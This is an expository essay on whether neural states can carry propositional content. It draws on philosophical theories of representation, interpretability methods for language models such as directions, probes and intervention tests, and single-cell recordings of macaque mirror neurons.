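# Can neural activity carry propositional content? Mirror neurons and the interpretation of artificial networks

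## Neural states, contents and propositions

Neuroscientists and AI researchers often say that activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network represents something, such as an edge, a grasping hand or the Golden Gate Bridge. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple numerical elements, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network performs some task. A state that represents something is about that thing, roughly as a map is about a town, and is more than an effect of it. Researchers and philosophers disagree over how much a neural state can represent. It may stand only for things and properties, or it may be able to represent that something is the case, for instance that a key is in a chest, or even that another person believes it is there.

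The test case from brain research is the mirror neuron, which fires both when an animal performs an action and when it observes another individual performing that action. Researchers have variously taken this firing to represent a movement, the movement's immediate goal, or the intention behind it.

Artificial networks raise the same problem but are easier to experiment on. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the internal operations of a language model in a way that no one can with a living brain. Yet knowing the numbers in a model exactly does not settle what they represent, if they represent anything.

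### Units, activation patterns and directions

A *unit* is one neuron in a brain or one numerical element of a layer in an artificial network. Experimenters usually describe a biological neuron's activity by its firing rate, while an artificial unit has a number, its activation. An artificial network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds numbers that describe a picture or a piece of text, the output layer holds the network's result, and any layer in between is a *hidden layer*. In the simplest networks, each hidden unit's activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, passed through a simple function such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with every input.

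An *activation pattern* is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) giving the values of many units at one moment. In an invented example, a hidden layer has three units and the network receives four pictures.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping cat | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Running cat | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

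The combination in the last column separates the cats from the dog and the teapot, since it is at least 3 for both cats and at most 1 for the other two. No single unit separates them. Unit 1 has the same value for the sleeping cat and the dog, unit 2 is higher for the teapot than for the sleeping cat, and unit 3 has the same value for the sleeping cat and the teapot.

That combination is a *direction*, a weighted combination of units along which one can measure or change an activation pattern. Here the direction is v = (1, 1, −1). To measure a pattern a along it, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

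v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃

For the running cat this gives 1×1 + 1×5 − 1×3 = 3. Geometrically, each pattern is a point in three-dimensional space and v is an arrow. Dividing the sum by the arrow's length (√3 here) gives the point's distance along the arrow. An experimenter can also move a pattern along the arrow by adding v to it. For the teapot, this changes (0, 2, 1) to (1, 3, 0) and raises the reading from 1 to 4, the same as the sleeping cat's. Whether the network would then treat the teapot as a cat depends on what the later layers do with those numbers.

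With three weights and a free choice of threshold, some direction will split these four patterns into any two groups, including the sleeping cat and the teapot against the running cat and the dog. So the success of v on four pictures is no evidence that the layer has anything to do with cats. For that, v would need to work on many pictures that were not used to choose it.

Layers in real networks are much wider. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the main internal channel of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 language model, has over 10,000 units for each token (a word or piece of a word), though the exact figure is proprietary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea that a concept might spread across many units to papers published in 1986 by Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators. One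 of those papers showed that networks can learn such distributed codes for themselves.

### Vehicles and their contents

Even a direction that always picked out cats might not represent them. Philosophers distinguish a *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries a content, from the *content*, which is what the state represents. The three letters of the written word "cat" belong to the vehicle, not to cats. The direction v = (1, 1, −1) is likewise a mathematical object, and its content, if it has any, would be cats. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists single neurons and the activity of whole populations among the proposed vehicles. He adds that one can call something a vehicle without deciding which content it carries, or whether it carries any.

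A state that has content can be wrong. Martínez gives the example of scrub jays that are misled about where their food is. Their inner state presents the food as being in one place when it is in another. If the content of v is *cat*, a high reading for a fox is a mistake about the fox, but if v has no content, the reading is only a number with a cause. Which description is correct depends on what fixes a vehicle's content, and philosophers have rival theories about that.

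AI researchers often blur this distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning papers sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whether or not it has a clear role in carrying content. The word "feature" causes more confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by it: a single neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary of directions, and a component of a circuit. All four are parts of the model and therefore candidate vehicles. But researchers also use "feature" for properties of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a review. "The model has a cat feature" may mean that some part of the model tracks cats, or it may make the stronger claim that the model represents them.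 It is safest to use *feature* only for the property that a unit or direction is said to track, which leaves open whether the model represents that property.

### Concepts and propositions

Some contents, such as *cat*, *grasping* and *green*, name a thing or a property. Others are *propositions*, which are what declarative sentences say and are either true or false. *The cat is on the mat* is a proposition, but *cat* is not, because it can't be true or false. A proposition is also distinct from the words used to express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition.

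Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. On one view, they are made up of concepts. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The second view has the awkward result that *1 + 1 = 2* and *the cosine of 0 is 1* are the same proposition, since mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so anyone who believes the first also believes the second. Neither view requires the vehicle that carries a proposition to look like a sentence. Chalmers is willing to count a mouse's map-like representation of places as propositional, because a map can also be right or wrong about how things are.

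A well-known direction in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the simpler kind of content. Anthropic's researchers found that it becomes active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for photographs of it. Even if this direction represents the bridge, its activity does not represent the bridge as long, orange, or closed for repairs. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction. They treat directions like this one as a form of conceptual understanding, and they place the grasp of facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, one tier higher because it requires the model to connect one concept with another.

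The line between concepts and propositions is harder to draw for detectors. A high reading along a cat direction could represent the concept *cat* or the proposition *there is a cat here*. The second interpretation makes better sense of the mistake about the fox, since the concept *cat* alone is not wrong about anything. A system does not have to be complicated to have propositional content. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees. A simple device may therefore have propositional content while a direction in a large language model represents only a concept.

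Chalmers uses this difference to divide *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what an AI system does in terms of its internal mechanisms. *Conceptual interpretability* is the part that aims to identify the concepts a system is using, and *propositional interpretability* is the part that aims to identify its attitudes to propositions. Identifying the concepts is not enough to identify the attitudes. If a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, for example, the system could be representing either *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*.

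Adding *not* to the list of active concepts would not settle what the system represents, because the list does not specify how the concepts fit together. If the active concepts are *not*, *kill*, *humans*, *protect* and *dogs*, the system might be representing that it should protect dogs and not kill humans, or that it should kill humans and not protect dogs.

### Attitudes to propositions

A proposition does not specify anyone's stance towards it. Such a stance, for example believing the proposition, wanting it or intending it, is called a *propositional attitude*. The Stanford entry gives the standard form of attitude reports as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. Ana believes that the key is in the chest, Ben wants it to be there, and Chloe merely supposes that it is, so that she can work out who could have put it there. All three have attitudes to the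 same proposition, but Ana will look in the chest if she needs the key, Ben will put the key there if he finds it elsewhere, and Chloe need not do anything.

They also differ in what happens when the proposition is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates belief from desire by *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If the key is under the mat, Ana is mistaken, Ben is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and Chloe is neither. Some attitudes also come in degrees. A person who thinks the probability of rain today is one in four has a *credence* of 0.25 in the proposition that it will rain today.

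Chalmers cares about this in AI for a practical reason. A system that represents the outbreak of a war may be treating the war as something that has happened or as its goal. The proposition could be the same in both cases, but the level of danger would clearly differ.

In very simple systems, content and stance may be hard to separate. Martínez describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's distinction between indicative contents, which inform, and imperative contents, which direct behaviour. Some representations do both at once, and Millikan called these "pushmi-pullyu" representations. It would be artificial to settle the content of such a state first and then look for a separate belief or desire.

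Whether any of this vocabulary applies to machines is contested. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents risks treating them as human. Chalmers avoids the problem by speaking of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which cover a system's goals and its models of the world without presupposing a mind. This makes the question easier to ask, but a researcher who says that an activation pattern is a goal still has to show that it functions as one.

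At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. In the Stanford entry's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom comes to him. His belief is *occurrent* when it comes to mind and *dispositional* the rest of the time, when he still has it and the right prompt would bring it out. Chalmers applies the distinction to artificial networks, where activations would hold the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. A language model writing a recipe may have no activation that concerns France, but its weights may still guarantee that it would answer "Paris" if asked for the French capital. The brain's nearest equivalent to weights is the strength of its synapses, which a recording of firing does not directly reveal.

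So a snapshot of activity in either kind of network will miss most of what the system could be said to believe. Searching the weights for one stored item per belief would not solve this, because some beliefs may have no item of their own. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven, presumably without having stored that separately. Philosophers call such beliefs *implicit*, and the Stanford entry warns against confusing them with dispositional ones. Strict dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, so no momentary activation could be a belief, whatever its content.

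### Three separate questions

Claims about what a neuron, a unit or a direction "encodes" often run together three questions:

- Does the state represent anything?
- If it does, is its content a proposition?
- If its content is a proposition, does the system believe it or want it?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The rings of a tree vary reliably with its age, but as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them, so on many accounts they represent nothing to the tree. The Golden Gate direction may well represent something without representing a proposition. And a language model that summarises a story about a hidden key might represent that the key is in the chest without treating this as a fact about the world or having it as a goal.

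Mirror neurons complicate matters because the disputed proposition can itself be about an attitude. Suppose a monkey watches an experimenter reach for food, and some state in the monkey's brain represents that the experimenter wants to eat it. The wanting is then part of the content and belongs to the experimenter. The monkey's own attitude to that proposition, if it has one, would be closer to belief, and the monkey may not want anything.

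## What makes a neural state represent something

The tree ring example suggests that a reliable cause is not enough to give a neural state content. Most accounts of what else is needed draw on three conditions, which concern information, use and error. Philosophers disagree over whether a state must meet all three, and even meeting all three may not settle what the state's content is.

### Information, use and error

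The *information condition* is that a state represents something only if it varies reliably with it. One common measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about a property. For a property Z and a state h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before observing the state, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing it. Suppose half of a large set of pictures show cats, and a unit is active for 90% of the cat pictures and 10% of the others. Without the unit, a picture is equally likely to show a cat or not, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. With it, a guess can be right nine times out of ten, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The unit therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a picture shows a cat.

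Information of this kind is too common to be sufficient for content. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a heart rate would then represent excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the cats would also represent the unit. Such information doesn't pick out a single content either. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. In large networks, chance correlations are a further problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a mathematical proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size.

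The *use condition* is that a state represents something only if the system uses the state as a guide to that thing. To test this, an experimenter has to change the state and see what else changes. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the monkey's nervous system may carry information about motion, but interventions on the visual area MT alter the monkey's decisions. If changing some other area had no such effect, that area would fail the use condition for this task, even if a researcher could easily read the direction from it.

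A neural pattern's effect on behavior must also fit its supposed content. Cutting off the oxygen supply to MT would change the monkey's decisions, even though the oxygen does not represent the dots. If a pattern represents leftward motion, producing it artificially should make the monkey report leftward motion, not just make it worse at the task.

The *error condition* is that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. The evidence that a state can do so is a misfire, in which the state occurs without the thing and the system behaves as though the thing were there. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, reacted to sockets exactly as it does to faces. (Real recordings show some difference.) The response would be an error if its content were *a face*, but accurate if its content were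 *a face or a face-like object*. Baker and colleagues think it counts as an error only relative to a task such as identifying other humans.

Mutual information cannot supply the missing standard. A unit that is silent for 90% of cats and active for 90% of everything else also carries 0.53 bits about cats. Malfunction alone isn't misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a pineal gland that fails to secrete melatonin, which is a malfunction but doesn't make the gland wrong about anything.

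### The frog and the disjunction problem

Much of the philosophical debate about error uses the example of a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, and found four types of fibre. Fibres of one type respond best when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in lighting do not affect this response, and a moving background alone does not produce it. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name suits how frogs feed, since a frog will starve among food that does not move.

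In the version philosophers discuss, the frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter sends past it. The same neuron fires each time. Whether its firing at a pellet is a mistake depends on what the firing represents.

| Content of the firing | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *There is a fly* | right | wrong | wrong |
| *There is food* | right | right | wrong |
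| *There is a small, dark, moving thing* | right | right | right |
| *There is a fly or a pellet* | right | wrong | right |

These are *rival contents*, meaning different contents that fit the same recorded responses equally well. All of them are propositions, so the difficulty of choosing between them arises even for a state that can clearly be right or wrong. The complaint that mirror-neuron data allow unlimited contents arises for the same reason.

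The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. But pellets cause the firing just as flies do, so its content would have to include pellets, and the frog could never be wrong about one. Any apparent mistake would add another item to the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory yields contents of the form "A or B" where the content should be just A. The theory also fails in cases where nobody makes a mistake. In the Stanford entry's example, Mick talks about his childhood dog, and this reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott's thought is about a cat, although talk of a dog caused it.

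A neuron's firing also has a chain of causes. Light reflected from the fly reaches the frog's eye and produces a pattern on the retina before any signal reaches the brain. A theory needs a reason to say that the neuron represents something in the pond rather than the light or the retinal pattern.

### What fixes the content

Fred Dretske starts from a strict notion of information. A state *indicates* something if, given certain background conditions, the state never occurs without that thing. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells. Since indication leaves no room for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. It acquires that function when evolution or learning recruits it to control some movement because of what it indicates. Error is then possible because a state can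 fail to indicate what it is supposed to, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

Dretske saw a difficulty in his own theory. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into water with little oxygen, which they need to survive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, and both descriptions seem reasonable. He suggested that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be the content instead. Barry Loewer replied that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the complete list of nearer causes up to then could still be the content.

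Fodor tried to explain content without appealing to functions. His theory of *asymmetric dependence* appeals instead to how some causal connections depend on others. Crumpled paper blowing past may trigger someone's *cat* state, but only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering the state, paper would too, but cats would still trigger it if paper stopped. The state's content is therefore *cat*. Flies trigger the frog's neuron only because they are small, dark and moving, and Fodor accepted that the neuron represents things of that kind. On this view, the frog represents the pellet correctly. The theory does not explain what makes these dependencies hold, and it applies only to an "intact" perceiver. The Stanford entry observes that this restriction seems to bring back the notion of proper functioning that Fodor wanted to avoid.

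For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. For the frog's neuron, the consumer is the mechanism that catches prey. That mechanism survived through evolution because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. So Millikan takes the content to be *there's frog food*, and firing at a pellet is an error. On her theory, the neuron need never have been reliable, as long as food was there often enough to keep the mechanism in existence.

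Critics object that evolutionary success depended on too many conditions to include them all in a state's content. Snapping at an infected fly, or with a crow standing nearby, did no ancestral frog any good, yet it would be odd to include the absence of crows in the content. Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with a thought experiment about the *kimu*, imaginary creatures that can't see colour until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state can represent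 properties that did not cause it, as when a tortoise recognises something as food although nutritional value is invisible.

Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state and asks what it evolved to respond to. Natural selection could have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, but not for responding to nutritional value, because the system is not sensitive to it. By the same reasoning, the kimu's state represents red. Neander answers the problem of causal chains by arguing that the visual system evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. On her account, the frog's response to the pellet is correct, but other errors remain possible. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

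Biology does not clearly decide between Millikan and Neander. The function of a heart is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals to survive. But the frog's ancestors got food by detecting small moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped them to survive. The choice may depend on what one wants to explain. Neander's answer suits a neuroscientist who varies the size, colour and movement of a stimulus to find out what a cell responds to. Millikan's is more useful for explaining why snapping usually feeds the frog. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau are content to leave the frog's case indeterminate, though indeterminacy is harder to accept for human beliefs.

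### Swampman and trained networks

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all make content depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case awkward for any such theory. By coincidence, particles in a swamp come together to form an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, *Swampman*, walks and talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary or personal past, so on a historical theory he has no beliefs and his words mean nothing.

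Dretske compared Swampman to a car that a storm assembles by chance in a junkyard. The car is an exact copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nothing ever gave the gauge the function of measuring fuel, so it is not broken. Millikan and Neander reply that they are explaining what representation is, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A liquid that only looked like water would not be water, and Swampman's states might only look like representations. This reply is less convincing if consciousness depends only on the present state of the body. Swampman would then have a sensation of red, and it would presumably seem to him that he was seeing something red, which already looks like a state with content.

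An artificial network has no evolutionary past either, but it usually has a training history. Several philosophers had extended accounts of function beyond natural selection, Dretske to conditioning and Papineau to learning. Nicholas Shea thinks that Swampman would begin without settled contents and acquire them as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. Landau and Keren take this to show that the lack of an evolutionary history need not be a decisive obstacle for language models.

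Training a neural network is fairly similar to evolution. On Larry Wright's definition, Z is the function of X if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. So a connection that helps a model choose plural verbs is there partly because it had that effect. Training doesn't involve a population of competing networks, but selection doesn't require one if it can work by keeping what succeeds without copying it, as Justin Garson has proposed. Anyone who thinks conditioning can give functions to states of a rat's brain has little reason to deny that gradient descent can do the same for states of a network.

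It is less clear what functions a language model's activations would have. The first stage of training rewards the model for predicting the next token, not for being right about the world. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post on interpretability, argues that a model that predicts well is not misrepresenting anything "by its own lights". If it continues a conspiracy theory convincingly, it has done what this training rewarded. Later stages reward other things and may give the same activations further functions.

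On a strict historical theory, experiments on a model's current state cannot establish whether it represents anything. If a file of random numbers happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, the two models would give identical results under every measurement and intervention, yet only the trained one would represent anything on this theory. A researcher who accepted the theory would therefore have to examine the training record as well as the activations. That record exists for a trained model, but there is no comparable record of the frog's evolution.

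### Harding's tests for language models

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding turns the three conditions into experiments. She suggests that a layer's activation patterns represent a property of the input if they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and a single pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

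To test whether activation patterns carry information about a property, a researcher trains a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the property from the patterns, and tests it on new inputs. The probe's average cross-entropy loss, in bits, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property Z that remains once the pattern h is known. A low loss therefore guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the two.

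To test whether a model uses the information about a property in a pattern of activity, the researcher alters the pattern so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose a text begins "the man with the children" and the model, which has to supply a verb, puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring the two closer to an even split. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model had been using the subject's number, since both verbs are singular.

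Harding's test for misrepresentation changes the activity pattern towards the truth. In an invented example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the pattern towards *noun*, with everything else unchanged, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If it does not, misrepresentation at that layer does not explain the error.

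Nobody can run these tests perfectly. We don't know how later layers read a pattern, so a probe can only stand in for that process, and no researcher can check every other property that an intervention might disturb. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding allows that there may then be no fact about which one the layer represents, as in the frog's case.

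*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of her account. It objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general. That is a real drawback, since a model might use the same information about nouns to translate a sentence and to judge its grammar. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. But the concept of representation still involves the possibility of error, because saying that a layer represents "waltzes" as a verb implies that the layer is wrong if the word is not a verb.

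### Three levels of claim

Researchers who disagree about whether a state is a representation may mean different things by the word. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be usable, meaning relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could read, or both. The retina carries information about which objects are in view, but no simple decoder can extract it, and one job of the visual system is to reformat it. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. A successful linear probe supports a Level 2 claim, while Harding's interventions are meant to test Level 3 claims.

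Baker and colleagues do not regard the higher levels as better. Someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by its sound has a stored pattern that does almost nothing until they learn the language, and a Level 3 study would miss it. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some published at a lower level than the one at which they thought, and none published at a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about their representations than their experiments establish.

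Even Level 3 evidence does not settle what a neural state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey, but philosophers still disagree about whether its activity represents food or small moving objects.

### Whether content explains anything

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), doubts that neurons like the frog's represent anything. The firing pin of a gun is a causal relay that responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody supposes that it represents the trigger. If a neuron does nothing except fire when something small moves past and set off a tongue strike, calling it a representation seems to add nothing to the explanation. Ramsey is more sympathetic to treating internal maps and models as representations, because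 their parts stand in for parts of the world and the system works something out by operating on them.

Dretske could reply that the neuron's information explains why evolution connected it to the tongue, but the same kind of explanation applies to a firing pin, which a gunsmith installs because of what it responds to. A stronger reply is that Ramsey's causal story, which follows the signal from the retina to the tongue, explains why the tongue moves but not why moving it there so often feeds the frog. Explaining that requires describing how the neuron's firing relates to things outside the frog.

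Shea bases his realism about content on this point in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He defines a system's *task functions* as, roughly, outcomes that it produces robustly and that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. The system's internal states have content when their correlations with the world, or a structural match with it, help to explain how the system achieves those outcomes. Whether the system represents the world correctly then explains whether it succeeds or fails. These facts about the system and its history would hold even if no scientist had ever described it.

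Frances Egan defends a *deflationary* view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She thinks a computational theory of vision needs to specify the mathematical function a mechanism computes and how the mechanism computes it. For example, a mechanism might take in light intensities and calculate where they change most sharply. It would compute the same function in an environment where sharp changes in intensity had nothing to do with the edges of objects. Egan regards the claim that its output represents *edges* as a gloss that connects the mathematics with the abilities the theorist wants to explain. The gloss has to suit what the mechanism responds to and how the animal lives, but it also depends partly on the theorist's purposes, so someone studying frog vision and someone studying frog diets could reasonably choose different glosses.

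Baker and colleagues think that once researchers recognise how many notions of representation are useful, it no longer matters much which states *really* are representations, though one can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a particular notion requires. Egan and Shea could agree about that structure, and about the result of every recording and intervention, and still disagree on whether the frog's neuron is wrong about the pellet. Shea thinks the answer depends on the frog, its surroundings and its past, while Egan thinks it also depends on what someone wants the word "wrong" to explain.

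## What single mirror neurons respond to

The rival contents of the frog's neuron all concerned a thing in front of the frog. With a mirror neuron, the rivals also include a state of someone else's mind. Suppose a monkey watches a person pick up a raisin from a tray, and one of the monkey's neurons fires. The firing could represent:

- the *movement*, meaning the path, speed and changing shape of the hand (its kinematics);
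- the *grip*, meaning how the hand takes hold of the raisin, for instance between the thumb and index finger (a precision grip);
- the *motor goal*, meaning the immediate outcome that the movement is for, here grasping the raisin;
- the *intention*, meaning what the person plans to do, such as eat the raisin.

To test whether a mirror neuron responds to a movement, its motor goal or the purpose behind it, experimenters compare actions that share some of these but not others. Someone who mimes grasping a raisin makes much the same movement as someone who grasps one, but without grasping anything. A precision grip, the whole hand or a pair of pliers can achieve the same motor goal, and a person may grasp the raisin to eat it or to put it in a jar. If a cell's firing changes while the movement stays the same, for example, the cell is not responding to the movement alone.

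### The Parma recordings

Becchio (2025), in *Mirror Neurons*, traces the discovery to 1992. Researchers in Parma were studying area F5, a part of the macaque's premotor cortex where neurons fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears things. Many of these neurons also fired when the monkey saw an experimenter do something similar, such as putting food on a table or taking it from a colleague's hand. The researchers concluded that the meaning of an observed action, not only its appearance, could activate the cells.

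Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996), from the same laboratory, published a much fuller account in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. They recorded from 532 neurons in two monkeys. An experimenter grasped, placed and manipulated food and other objects in front of the monkey. The experimenter also waved, made threatening gestures, mimed grasps without an object, and picked things up with tools. Ninety-two neurons (17%) fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched the experimenter act. Food alone, faces and gestures did not activate them. Just over half responded to only one kind of observed action, most often grasping.

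While the monkeys watched, electrodes over four hand and mouth muscles detected no activity, and none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex fired. This is evidence that the monkeys weren't making small movements of their own. All 14 cells tested in darkness still fired when the monkey grasped, so they didn't fire only because the monkey saw its hand.

The match between what a cell responded to in execution and in observation varied a great deal:

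| Type of cell | Number | Relation between execution and observation |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly congruent | 29 | The same action, done in the same way |
| Broadly congruent | 7 | One grip in execution, several grips in observation |
| Broadly congruent | 46 | One action in execution, two or more actions in observation |
| Broadly congruent | 3 | Grasping by hand in execution, by hand or mouth in observation |
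| Non-congruent | 7 | No clear relation |

One strictly congruent cell fired when the experimenter used an index finger to get food out of a small well, and when the monkey did the same. It did not fire when the monkey picked up food with a precision grip. Cells like this give little support to the idea that mirror neurons represent goals, because the monkey got food either way.

The three cells that responded to both hand and mouth grasps fit the goal hypothesis better, since the two movements look so different. Gallese and colleagues suggest that they found so few of these cells because their electrodes were mostly in the hand region of F5.

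The group of 46 is harder to interpret. For example, a cell may fire when the monkey grasps an object but not when it manipulates one, yet respond to the sight of either action. If the cell's content is *grasping*, its firing is an error whenever the monkey is watching someone manipulate an object. If its content is *grasping or manipulating*, it should also fire when the monkey itself manipulates an object. This is the disjunction problem again, made harder because execution and observation suggest different answers.

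Later recordings showed even less agreement. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* that in their group's earlier work the match within single cells was no better than chance. In their new analysis, they compared each cell's full ranking of four grips in execution and in observation, and counted only 67 of 240 mirror neurons as congruent. Many cells that fire in both conditions therefore do not distinguish between grips in the same way in each.

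### Hidden grasps

If mirror neurons represent the goal of an action, some of them might respond even when the monkey cannot see the grasp. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, tested this on 37 F5 mirror neurons. An experimenter reached for an object behind a metal frame. In some trials an opaque screen covered half of the frame, so the hand disappeared before it reached the object. The experimenter also made the same movement with no object there. With the screen in place, the two movements looked the same, and the monkey could tell them apart only by knowing whether there was an object behind the screen.

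Nineteen of the 37 cells responded to the hidden grasp. Seven fired as strongly as when the whole action was visible, nine fired less, and the other three fired more or gave a mixed result. The two cells that the paper describes most fully fired during the hidden grasp but not during the hidden mime. Infrared markers on the experimenter's fingers showed nearly identical movements in the grasp and the mime, so the visible movement alone cannot explain the difference. The mimed reach also started in the same way, so these cells were not just continuing to respond to the start of the reach.

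Hickok (2009), in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, offers the simpler explanation that the monkey keeps the object in working memory and its brain uses this memory as it would use the sight of the object. Umiltà and colleagues had already argued that the mirror neurons weren't storing the object, because a cell that did so should start firing when the object appears and keep firing, whereas these cells fired in time with the experimenter's action. But Hickok's proposal is compatible with other cells storing the object and the mirror neuron responding to the combination of a remembered object and an approaching hand. The mirror neuron's content could then be just *a hand is moving to an object*.

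### The sound of an action

Some actions can also be recognised by their sound. In *Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions*, Kohler, Keysers and colleagues (2002) recorded from 497 F5 neurons in three monkeys. Of these, 63 fired both when the monkey performed a hand action and when it heard the sound of one, usually a peanut breaking or paper tearing. The researchers also tested 32 neurons with loud noises, animal calls and other arousing sounds, and only five responded, all weakly.

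A stricter test used two different actions for each of 33 neurons. The monkey saw each action, heard it, saw and heard it together, or performed it. Twenty-two of the neurons responded more strongly to one action than to the other, and it was the same action whether the monkey heard it or saw it.

A sound has no hand shape, and Kohler and colleagues concluded that the cells represent the meaning of an action. But breaking a peanut takes particular finger movements, and the sound might activate a representation of those movements. The cells could also represent just the outcome, *a peanut has broken*, and not anyone's goal. One cell fits this interpretation fairly well. It fired strongly when the monkey saw and heard a peanut break, less when the monkey only heard it, and not at all when the monkey only saw it.

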